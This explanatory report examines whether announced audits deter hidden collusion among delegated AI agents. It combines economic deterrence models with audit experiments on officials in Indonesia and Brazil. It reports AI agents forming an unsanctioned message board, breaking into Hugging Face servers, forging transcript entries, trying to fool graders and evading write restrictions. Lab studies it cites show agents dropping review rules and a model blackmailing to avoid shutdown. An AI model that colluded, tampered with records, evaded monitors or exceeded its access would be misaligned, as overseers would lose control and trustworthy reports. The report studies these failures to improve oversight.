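# Which monitoring designs deter hidden collusion among delegated AI agents

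## What is hidden collusion, and how is monitoring supposed to deter it?

Hidden collusion is cooperation between agents that breaks the rules of whoever they work for and does not show in the ordinary records of their work. Governments have long encountered it among officials, inspectors and suppliers. It now also arises among AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and act with some autonomy, because companies give groups of them long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

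A principal is a person or organisation that delegates work and expects it to be done according to certain rules. A delegated agent is an AI system or human official that acts for the principal with some discretion. Suppose a city roads department, the principal, hires a contractor to resurface a street and sends an inspector to measure the asphalt. The contractor and the inspector are both its agents. They collude if the contractor lays a thinner layer than the contract requires and the inspector signs the certificate anyway for a share of the saving. The collusion is hidden from the department because the contract, invoice and signed certificate in its file all agree.

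Something similar can happen when a software company runs two AI agents that write code and review each other's changes. The company requires reviewers to run the tests before approving a change. Each agent approves the other's changes without running the tests, so both finish sooner, and the log shows two approvals. The agents may never have discussed the arrangement.

### Delegation as an economic problem

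Economists study such cases with the principal-agent model, which assumes that the agent knows things the principal does not and may have different goals. Hidden action, or "moral hazard", is what the agent does unseen once it has the job, as when an inspector never gets out of the car. Hidden information, or "adverse selection", is what the agent knows about itself beforehand, as when a contractor bids for a job knowing that its crew is incompetent. Agency loss is the gap between the result the principal wanted and the result it gets.

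*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. The owner cannot see whether the worker digs hard, but can see whether the result is a good find worth $2,000 or a poor one worth $500. The chance of a good find is two-thirds if the worker digs hard and one-third if the worker shirks. On a fixed wage the worker shirks, since digging hard takes effort and earns nothing extra, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only after a good find, is just large enough to make the effort worthwhile for the worker. It raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433, even though the owner still cannot see the digging.

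They propose analysing groups of AI agents in the same terms. In a typical group, a supervising program splits a task, hands out the pieces and combines the answers. It cannot see everything its agents do. Each agent works from its own context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once. Nobody can reliably read an agent's intentions from its billions of numerical parameters, and the reasoning that precedes an answer often never reaches the supervisor. A supervisor could in principle go through all of it, but would spend the effort delegation was supposed to save.

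Economic models assume agents who calculate their advantage, and language models may not do this. Rauba and colleagues reply that rationality is a useful simplification even for people, and that it suits AI agents better because developers train them to optimise an objective. This seems too quick. Training a model towards high scores does not establish that the finished agent will weigh a penalty against a gain when it is told about an audit, and the paper does not test this experimentally. The paper also mainly considers a single agent that hides something from its principal. Collusion does further damage, because the roads department loses the independent check on the contractor that it hired the inspector to provide.

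### Where cooperation becomes collusion

The software company wants its agents to cooperate, because they are more useful when they share results, divide the work and adjust to one another. Collusion takes the same skills, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish it from cooperation, and researchers draw the line in different places.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, but notes that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as agents secretly coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) leaves out secrecy and follows economists in describing collusion as a coordinated deviation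 from rules for an advantage at the expense of others. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx and colleagues, 2026), which documents a second group of OpenAI agents, uses the word to mean that agents cooperated for an advantage in a way their developers did not intend.

*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the LessWrong forum that followed METR's report, made the disagreement explicit. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that catches another breaking into a data centre and alerts a human auditor. From the intruder's point of view, the monitor and the auditor are colluding against it. A commenter replied that collusion means a secret agreement, so a monitor that openly reports what it sees is not colluding with anyone. But people readily described the OpenAI agents as colluding, although METR found little sign that they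 were trying to hide from humans.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that breaks the principal's rules or harms the principal's aims. It is hidden when the agents conceal it or the principal's ordinary records do not show it. The two code reviewers fit this definition even if neither has any notion of concealment. They also fit the definition in *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, in which an agent colludes when its interaction with other agents makes it depart from its assigned role.

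The slides of a *Cooperative AI seminar* classify collusion using two separate measurements. An AI judge looks for signs of collusion, and researchers measure whether the agents' actions gained them anything. Collusion is direct if the judge sees it and the actions work, attempted if the judge sees it but the actions achieve little, and hidden if the judge notices little but the actions work.

Intent is harder to handle. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues that tries to do without it. Under that definition, agents collude if they change their strategies so that every colluder ends up better off and every victim worse off. Applying it requires knowing what each agent counts as better, and it is unclear whether language models have stable preferences. The harm may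 also fall on a bystander outside the group. Rose and colleagues therefore let the system's operator decide which actions are harmful. Under their working definition, a group colludes if its members have communicated, whether directly, through others, or by observing one another's actions, and all of them then take the harmful action.

They would have preferred to require that the communication caused the harm, but testing that means replaying the episode without the messages, which is often impossible. Under the weaker definition, similar behavior can be mistaken for collusion because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, models with similar training data and designs can act alike without coordinating. Two reviewers that skip the same test may just share a flaw. The damage to the company is the same either way, but threatening punishment is a poor way to fix a flaw.

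### Preventing, detecting and deterring

A monitor is the person, program or AI model that watches the agents for the principal. An audit is a closer check of selected work after the agents have done it, with consequences if the auditor finds a violation. Monitoring can serve three aims.

Prevention makes collusion difficult or impossible to arrange. The roads department might pick the inspector on the morning of the visit, so the contractor has nobody to bribe in advance. Detection finds collusion that has already happened, which lets the department recover its money and dismiss the people responsible. Deterrence leads agents to commit fewer violations because they expect an audit to catch them, so if it works perfectly, the auditors find nothing.

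This makes deterrence hard to measure. When auditors catch fewer cheats than last year, contractors may have become more honest, or they may have become better at hiding. They may also have switched to a violation that the department watches less (displacement), such as laying asphalt of the proper thickness but billing for truckloads that never arrived. A convincing test of deterrence needs a measure of violations that does not depend on what the auditors find, such as samples that engineers drill from every street.

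### The basic deterrence condition

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*. It treats breaking the law as a choice like other choices. A person offends if the expected benefit of offending exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from an offence, f for the money value of the punishment, q for the overall chance of conviction, and U for the satisfaction that a person gets from a sum of money. The expected utility of offending, in Becker's essay, which a 1974 volume reprints, is

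q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y).

Raising either q or f makes this smaller. With audits it helps to split q in two, because the auditor has to select the work and then has to find the violation in it. If the agent is also risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average amount it stands to win or lose, the threat of an audit deters it when

p × d × F ≥ g.

Here p is the audit probability, d is the chance that an audit finds the violation, F is the penalty and g is the gain from colluding. F covers everything the agent loses when an audit finds the violation, including the gain if the agent has to hand it back.

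Suppose the contractor offers the inspector a $6,000 bribe. The department audits one job in ten, an audit detects thin asphalt half the time, and an inspector who is caught loses a job and pension worth $80,000. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.5 × $80,000 = $4,000, which is less than the bribe, so the inspector accepts. Raising the audit probability to 15% would raise the expected penalty to $6,000, just enough to deter the inspector. Raising the detection rate d to 0.75 or the penalty to $120,000 would have the same effect.

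More audits can only do so much. If the contractor disguises the thin patches so well that audits find only one in twenty, even auditing every job produces an expected penalty of just $4,000. Hidden collusion lowers d in this way because the inspector's certificate, which an auditor would normally check, is part of the fraud.

Colluding parties can also bargain over the bribe. Suppose the contractor saves $20,000 by laying thin asphalt and faces a penalty of $150,000. With p at 15% and d at 0.5, the contractor's expected penalty is $11,250, which leaves up to $8,750 for a bribe. The inspector is no longer tempted by $6,000 but may well accept $7,000. To prevent every such bargain, the two parties' expected penalties must add up to $20,000, which requires an audit probability of about 17.4%.

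For a risk-neutral offender, only the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity matters. Becker observed that the cheapest policy would then be to catch almost nobody and punish enormously. He also noted that judges widely believe certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, and cited studies of seven serious crimes across American states that usually found probability had the larger effect. In Becker's model this means that offenders like risk, but it could equally mean that people respond to threats in ways the model leaves out. A principal can threaten an enormous penalty only if the agent has that much to lose, and it is doubtful that software does.

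The condition also assumes that the agent knows p. Deterrence depends on the audit probability the agent believes, so an inspector who thinks the department audits one job in twenty expects to lose $2,000, whatever the true rate is. Officials pick up such beliefs from colleagues and newspapers, but an AI agent may have little information beyond its instructions.

The deterrence calculation also assumes that the agent cannot tell when an audit is coming. An inspector who knows that nobody will check Tuesday's job faces no chance of an audit that day, whatever the yearly average. Idowu and colleagues recommend some random audits so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny. Audit recognition, the ability to tell audited or tested situations from unwatched ones, invalidates the calculation even when the average audit probability is high.

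The agent must also have a reason to avoid the penalty. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues list penalties such as lower scores in training, the loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from further work. They reproduce a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple price-setting programs learned to keep prices high together. When the researchers built a penalty for above-average prices into the learning rule, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. This is good evidence that penalties can shape a program while it learns, but much weaker evidence that a warning would restrain a language-model agent that has never experienced the penalty.

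### Why field experiments matter

Only observation can show whether real agents behave as the condition predicts, and the most obvious method, comparing behavior before and after monitoring begins, is misleading. Suppose the roads department announces audits for every project and finds thicker asphalt a year later. The asphalt may be thicker because its price dropped or because a newspaper scandal frightened the contractors. Departments also tend to announce audits after an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year would probably have followed anyway.

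A randomized field experiment is a study in a real workplace in which chance decides who gets the new rule. With 200 road projects, the department could draw 100 by lottery, tell those contractors to expect an audit, and leave the other 100 under the old rules. Engineers would then drill samples from all 200 streets. Falling prices and newspaper scandals would affect both groups, and the lottery gives honest contractors the same chance of being in either. The groups will still differ somewhat by luck, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck alone is likely to produce and attribute a much larger one to the announcement.

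From this, the department learns the average effect on those contractors, at that audit probability and with those penalties. Audits might have no effect in a country where courts rarely convict. A one-year experiment also can't show what happens once contractors have had five years to get to know the auditors. Contractors outside the lottery may hear about the audits and become more careful too, which would make the measured effect too small.

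Researchers can run the same AI agents from the same starting point hundreds of times, with and without announcing an audit, which no roads department can do. But most of these runs take place in invented settings with no real consequences, and an agent that recognises the setting as a test may behave differently in real use.

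## What have AI agents done when they had the chance to collude?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, the flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other route. In many of the tasks, 30–40% according to ExploitGym's creators, the specified weakness can't be used to get the flag. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

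OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, but they all fetched software from the same internal server. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents on that server and left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. The impossible tasks seem to have caused this, since they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

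### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board was running low on its budget, the amount of computation OpenAI allowed each run. It passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and this second agent began assigning work to others. METR estimates that the second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents split their assignments and passed the pieces on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to the second agent.

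The agents also invented rules for working together. They claimed jobs, asked one another to hold off, and vetoed plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

Some of the research required an agent to risk its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that might crash their environment, so that the others could learn from the result. Many agreed, and METR did not notice any free-riding. Unlike the roads department's contractor and inspector, who collude only if the bribe leaves both better off, these agents often helped when they expected nothing in return. That would make a penalty aimed at individual gain less effective. However,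 many volunteers risked little because they had concluded that their own task was already lost.

On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scoring program worked. About 700 agents took part over the following days. About 95% of these ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

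When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined it. An AI classifier reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely.

The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, but no agent alerted a human. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

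### A mistaken belief about the grader

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring did not depend on how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that an AI grader would read the transcript of each run, which records the agent's actions, and fail any agent that had cheated.

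The agents therefore put much of their effort into looking for ways to make impossible tasks appear solved, falsify the record of their actions and interfere with the grading. METR believes these projects made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of them. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts expressed clear interest in tampering with the record. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, though those METR found were all small, obvious tests. METR found no agent that had managed to rewrite an earlier part of its transcript, but it could have missed a thorough forgery.

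The agents thought an audit was certain, so they took the audit probability p to be close to one and tried to lower d, the chance that the audit would find the violation. The deterrence condition explains why they still cheated. An agent with an impossible task scores nothing whether it is honest or the grader catches it cheating. All it can lose is the gain from cheating, so F equals g, and the threat deters only if p × d equals one. Any disguise with some chance of fooling the grader is then worth trying. An additional penalty for cheating, or some credit for reporting that a task is impossible, would have changed this calculation.

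It is less clear what the agents would have done without the belief. They might have submitted the calculated flags, which is also cheating but does less damage than breaking into another company. If so, the imagined audit led them to commit a worse violation. But there was no comparison group of agents that knew nobody would read the transcripts, and METR did not establish what most agents finally submitted. At least one agent abandoned a more elaborate trick because it thought the calculated flag would probably be accepted anyway.

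The disguises were meant to fool an automated system. METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated graders and security checks, but it found only rare and weak signs that they were hiding from people. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read it.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both accounts can be true if the transcripts differ from those logs, or if the two organisations were describing different attempts. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to use such records as audit evidence.

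METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on, for most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and siding with the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the board, so the percentages describe agents that used it, not all the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

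### What OpenAI's monitoring noticed

OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. Its agents had been leaving one another messages on the same server since May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network traffic. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

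A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server, and a second investigation found that they had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI replaced the server, fixed the weakness it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that a message board existed or why it mattered.

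Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected, not yet knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July, another alarm, about activity inside OpenAI's own systems, led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. They connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

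The company's tools detected much of what the agents were doing, but they were set up to find intruders and failing machines. When staff came across cooperation between agents, they did not treat it as a violation. The agents had no penalty to learn from, so we can infer little from the incident about how agents behave once they have seen an audit lead to consequences.

OpenAI argues the safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the problem. It later ran an AI reviewer from its coding product over some of the transcripts, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose transcripts it already knew were bad. The test does not show how often the reviewer would interrupt honest work, or whether agents that knew about it would find ways around it.

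The agents' habit of contacting one another probably came from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes some kept doing so in settings without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept separate, rose sharply.

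### The German wiki

Another group of agents posted on a public website, although their developers had allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it. On 4 September 2026, collusion.wiki published about 18,000 of their posts, most of them from a German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were answering timed series of questions by searching the web. They had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, then about a minute for each of the rest.

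The agents found a way to write anyway, and made their first successful edit on 24 May. From mid-June they were openly asking one another for answers and pooling results. They also shared ways around their restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted such a technique, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. When the site's administrator began deleting their pages, an agent worked out the order of the deletions and put a backup copy where it would survive longer.

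Anyone could have read these messages, but the principal's ordinary records did not include them. The agents' answers were good, so a monitor that looked only at the answers would have seen no problem.

Von Arx and colleagues, who published the posts, say they could see what the agents wrote on the wiki but not the reasoning behind it, and could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. The agents called themselves OpenAI agents, which is part of the evidence for where they came from. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June and the posts almost stopped a day later, so the researchers infer that the company found the board and intervened. They think this group of agents was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

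The German wiki may be one case among many. Within hours of the publication, Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) noted hints that the agents had also used many other wikis. Six days after the publication, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteer researchers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered.

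### Collusion in laboratory experiments

Incidents show what agents can do, but not how often they do it or which features of the situation cause it. Shi and colleagues (2026) set up a much simpler situation, in which two agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, both agents complete a task and then decide whether to accept the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after reading the complete log of how its partner did it, and must otherwise reject it. The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

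After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reused the experiment with one of the models and calculated which verdicts this feedback rewards. A verdict earns ten points if it matches the truth, so if the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The partner was right about 87% of the time, so accepting, which broke the rule, earned about 8.7 points, and rejecting, as the rule required, earned about 1.3.

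Across ten models, the agents began accepting each other's work without the required log in 93.6% of the runs. In the first round they followed the rule, and then heard that they had been wrong to reject good work. Each agent kept private notes from one round to the next and gradually loosened the rule in them. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

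The models colluded at very different rates. Luo and colleagues rescored the original results for ten of the task sequences and found that both agents accepted without the log in 85% of rounds for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Gemma 4 31B. Claude Opus 4.6 also performed best on the tasks, so being good at them did not keep a model from colluding. The reward alone cannot explain the difference between models, because Gemma's agents got 86% of their tasks right and therefore faced nearly the same incentive as the others, but mostly resisted it.

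This may not be collusion, since the agents never agreed to cheat, and the principal gave them an impossible rule and then told them off for following it. A sensible employee might conclude that the employer no longer meant the rule. But Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents could send the complete log, and their untrained model still accepted work without it in 47.5% of its verdicts, or 35% under a more lenient test of whether the log had arrived. Much of the rule-breaking therefore persists when the rule is possible to follow. The experiment is better evidence of how mutual review decays than of a wish to deceive, and the software company's two code reviewers could become lax in the same way.

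A penalty for approving bad work may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, with an additional penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be faulty. Accepting without evidence still pays on average unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

With p at 0.87, the penalty has to be about 11 points, and it grows without limit as p approaches one. A more reliable partner requires a larger penalty because approving its work without checking it causes harm less often.

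Luo and colleagues instead trained the model by rewarding it for following the rule about evidence. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, even though the agents still received the same discouraging feedback. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The researchers could automatically check whether each log had arrived, but principals often have no such test for the violations they care about.

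Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, studied groups in which some agents might pursue a side goal at the expense of the rest. They chose tasks whose best possible joint result they could calculate, and measured collusion as regret, the amount by which the group fell short of that result. If the best plan is worth 100 points and a few agents steer the group to one worth 80, the regret is 20. Ordinary mistakes also produce regret, so the measure is most informative when researchers compare it with how the same agents perform without a chance to collude.

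Most of the models tested showed some tendency to collude when researchers gave a few of the agents a secret channel. The agents often planned to collude in their messages but then chose actions that did little harm to the joint task, so a monitor that read only the messages would have overestimated the damage. Because the researchers supplied the channel, though, the agents may have taken it as a hint to use it. The OpenAI agents were not given a channel and created their own.

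*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (March 2026) had language models act as government officials and used an AI judge to score the transcripts for rule-breaking and abuse of power. Among models that did not already score near the top of the scale, the way the simulated government distributed authority generally affected scores more than the choice of model did. This suggests that institutional design can affect how AI agents behave. But corruption scores do not measure collusion, because an official can abuse power alone. A model playing an official may also be imitating the many corrupt politicians in its training data.

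Instructions can change such results. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, and its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The experiments did not measure unauthorised messages between agents, which may respond differently.

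## Do announced audits deter collusion?

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2005) reports the most direct test of announced audits, a randomized field experiment in 608 villages on Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village typically received about $8,800 from a national programme, and an elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could collude with suppliers, who wrote receipts for more rock than they delivered and passed back part of the money. It could also steal on its own, by billing for labour that villagers had donated.

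The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, before construction began, that they would certainly be audited. The other 325 kept the usual chance. He randomized by subdistrict rather than by village so that news of the audits would be less likely to reach the comparison group. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, but officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public.

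To measure theft, Olken sent engineers who were not involved in the audits. They dug ten holes at random points in every road and used the layers to calculate how much sand, rock and gravel the road contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Some material always disappears during construction, for instance when sand blows off a truck, so the team built four short test roads from known quantities to check how much the method missed. Missing spending was the gap between what the village reported spending and what the engineers estimated. The villagers heard nothing about the survey until the engineers arrived.

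In the comparison villages, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages expecting an audit, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The estimated reduction ranges from 4.8 to 9.1 points, depending on the statistical method and whether culverts and other small structures are included. Olken settles on about 8. Chance could plausibly explain the smallest estimate but is unlikely to explain most of the others.

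The warning of an audit seems to have reduced missing money by itself, which is deterrence in the strict sense. Auditors visited some villages during construction, partly to show that the threat was real, but these villages had no less money missing than those that had so far only received the warning. The evidence that audits deter collusion is weaker. Missing materials, which usually take a supplier's false receipt to hide, fell from 24.0% to 16.2%, but that drop alone could be due to chance.

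### Why a certain audit left most of the theft in place

Raising the audit probability from 4% to 100% multiplies the expected penalty by 25, yet more than two-thirds of the missing money was still missing. *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the experiment, gives one reason. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and the auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any. Even when p equals one, stealing pays if the gain g is larger than d × F, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Here d was low because the receipts were part of the fraud, and F was usually embarrassment and repayment.

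The audits seem to have worked better where officials had more to lose. Missing spending fell by about 31 points more when the village head faced an election within two years, and the effect was strongest where the last election had been close. These estimates are imprecise, and the lottery did not determine which villages had elections coming.

Some of the wrongdoing may also have shifted to hiring. The auditors checked the accounts and inspected the road, but did not check whom the team had hired. About 30% of households had a member who worked on the road for pay. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get this work than in the comparison villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Officials who could no longer steal as much may have rewarded their families with jobs instead, or they may have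 hired people they trusted to build a better road. Olken calls the evidence suggestive but leans towards the first explanation, because villagers with many other social ties gained no similar advantage and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs.

Even so, Olken estimates that each audit produced about $245 more in benefits than it cost. Auditing one village in four would have been cheaper and might have prevented most of the same theft, but the experiment compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

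### Brazil's audit lottery

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports a randomized experiment that raised audit risk. In May 2009, Brazil's federal audit agency drew 120 municipalities in a public lottery and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This gave them an annual audit risk of 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. Among the municipalities the agency went on to audit, the share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing was about 10 percentage points lower in the higher-risk group than in the comparison group, where it was 18%. The share of purchases that were corrupt was about 15 points lower than the comparison group's 32%.

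Many of these violations were collusion between officials and firms, such as staging a fake tender or steering a contract to a favoured supplier. Most of the improvement came in purchases where officials could restrict who could bid. In the comparison group, 37% of such purchases showed corruption, and the higher audit risk cut that share by about 19 percentage points. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with and barely changed.

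The proportional fall was larger than in Java, although the audit probability rose far less. But the two studies used different measures. Zamboni and Litschig relied on what the auditors found, so officials who had become better at hiding corruption, for example by forging quotations, would look honest. They think this explains only part of the result, because violations that are hard to hide, such as skipping a compulsory auction, also became rarer.

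The same rise in audit risk had no detectable effect on health workers. In both groups, about half the households reported that community health workers visited less than once a month, the required minimum. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to sanctions. A corrupt purchasing official risks a fine and prison, and must document every step of a purchase. An absent health worker risks at most losing the job, and an auditor has little chance of proving that a clinic was closed on a particular morning months earlier. This fits the deterrence condition, but the lottery varied only the audit risk, not the penalties. The health workers also may not have known about the audits, because the agency sent its letter to the mayor.

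The political scientist Paul Lagunes similarly concluded from randomized experiments in Mexico and Peru that scrutiny changes officials' behavior when someone who can punish them backs it.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) used Brazil's regular audit lottery, which began in 2003, to measure how an audit affects later corruption. It compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the municipalities with a previous audit. The researchers did not run the lottery, but chance decided which municipalities had already been audited, so the comparison is randomized.

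Both groups faced the same chance of another audit, so the true probability cannot explain the difference. Avis and colleagues think that going through an audit made the risk seem greater to mayors, who did not know how many lotteries the government would hold during their term. News of other audits had a similar effect. In municipalities with local media, one additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%.

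An audit also made legal action against a municipality's officials 20% more likely. Under the assumptions of their model, Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. They found that audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as badly completed forms. Penalties can discourage stealing, but they do less to prevent carelessness. At the software company, an audit threat might therefore stop two reviewers from trading approvals, but they could still miss the same bug.

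An AI agent that begins each task with an empty memory will know about earlier audits, including audits of its own work, only if the principal or other agents tell it.

### Effects that fade or move elsewhere

Audits in Puerto Rico greatly reduced municipal corruption, but the effect did not last. The island's audit office visits municipalities in a fixed order, so mayors can predict when their turn will come. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) compared municipalities whose audit reports were published shortly before an election with those whose reports were published afterwards. The study was not a randomized experiment, but the fixed order makes it unlikely that the office timed its visits to suit particular mayors. Corruption was much lower where the reports came out before the election, by about 67% according to Zamboni and Litschig's account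 of the study. The difference had disappeared by the next round of audits.

Bobonis and colleagues think that voters rewarded mayors who responded to the audit but were still corruptible. A good report helped these mayors win re-election, and they did not stay honest afterwards. A company that gives its AI agents more freedom after one clean audit could make the same mistake, especially if the agents knew which work it would check.

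Auditing one place can raise or lower corruption in another. *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), a working paper that also uses Puerto Rican audits, estimates that reported corruption is 51% higher in municipalities where two-thirds of the neighbours undergo an audit timed before an election. In Brazil, audits of neighbouring municipalities reduced corruption. An experiment that compares audited places with their neighbours will therefore exaggerate the effect of an audit if corruption moves to the neighbours, and understate it if the audit also reduces corruption there.

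Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found that audits in Chile led public buyers to hold fewer auctions, even though competitive bidding is supposed to make favouritism harder. They compared public bodies just above and just below a cut-off that affected their chance of an audit, a method that approximates random assignment. The auditors' checklist required more checks for an auction than for a direct purchase from a chosen supplier, so auctions gave auditors more opportunities to find a mistake.

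AI agents could respond similarly. If the software company audits only large code changes, two colluding agents can split a large change into several small ones. Brazilian auditors regularly caught officials splitting purchases to stay below the amount at which an auction became compulsory.

### Telling a model the odds of an audit

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (ICML 2026) tested AI models with an announcement similar to the Indonesian one. It used a scenario from Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which a model learns that a company is about to shut it down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. The researchers stated the probability of an audit in the model's instructions as 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%, and counted how often the model did something harmful.

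Harmful behaviour became less common as the stated probability rose, falling by 18 to 49 percentage points across the three models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The models also discussed the probability more in their written reasoning. This shows they noticed it, but is weaker evidence that it caused the change, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour.

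The researchers also varied who would suffer from the model's actions. In one version, engineers would lose their jobs, and in another the company would deactivate other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their behaviour did not change consistently. Both consequences fall on someone else, so we cannot infer from this result how the models would react to a larger penalty of their own.

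Blackmail by a single agent differs from collusion because a colluding agent has a partner, which can dismiss the warning, offer a larger share of the gain or suggest a better disguise. A supplier in the Java villages could do all of these things. The three models also date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

Telling a model that the chance of an audit is zero assures it that nobody will look, which may make it behave worse than if the instructions had not mentioned audits. Part of the difference between the 0% and 95% conditions would then come from that assurance and not from deterrence. A principal deciding whether to announce audits needs to know how announcing them compares with not mentioning them.

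### A written ban, with and without fines

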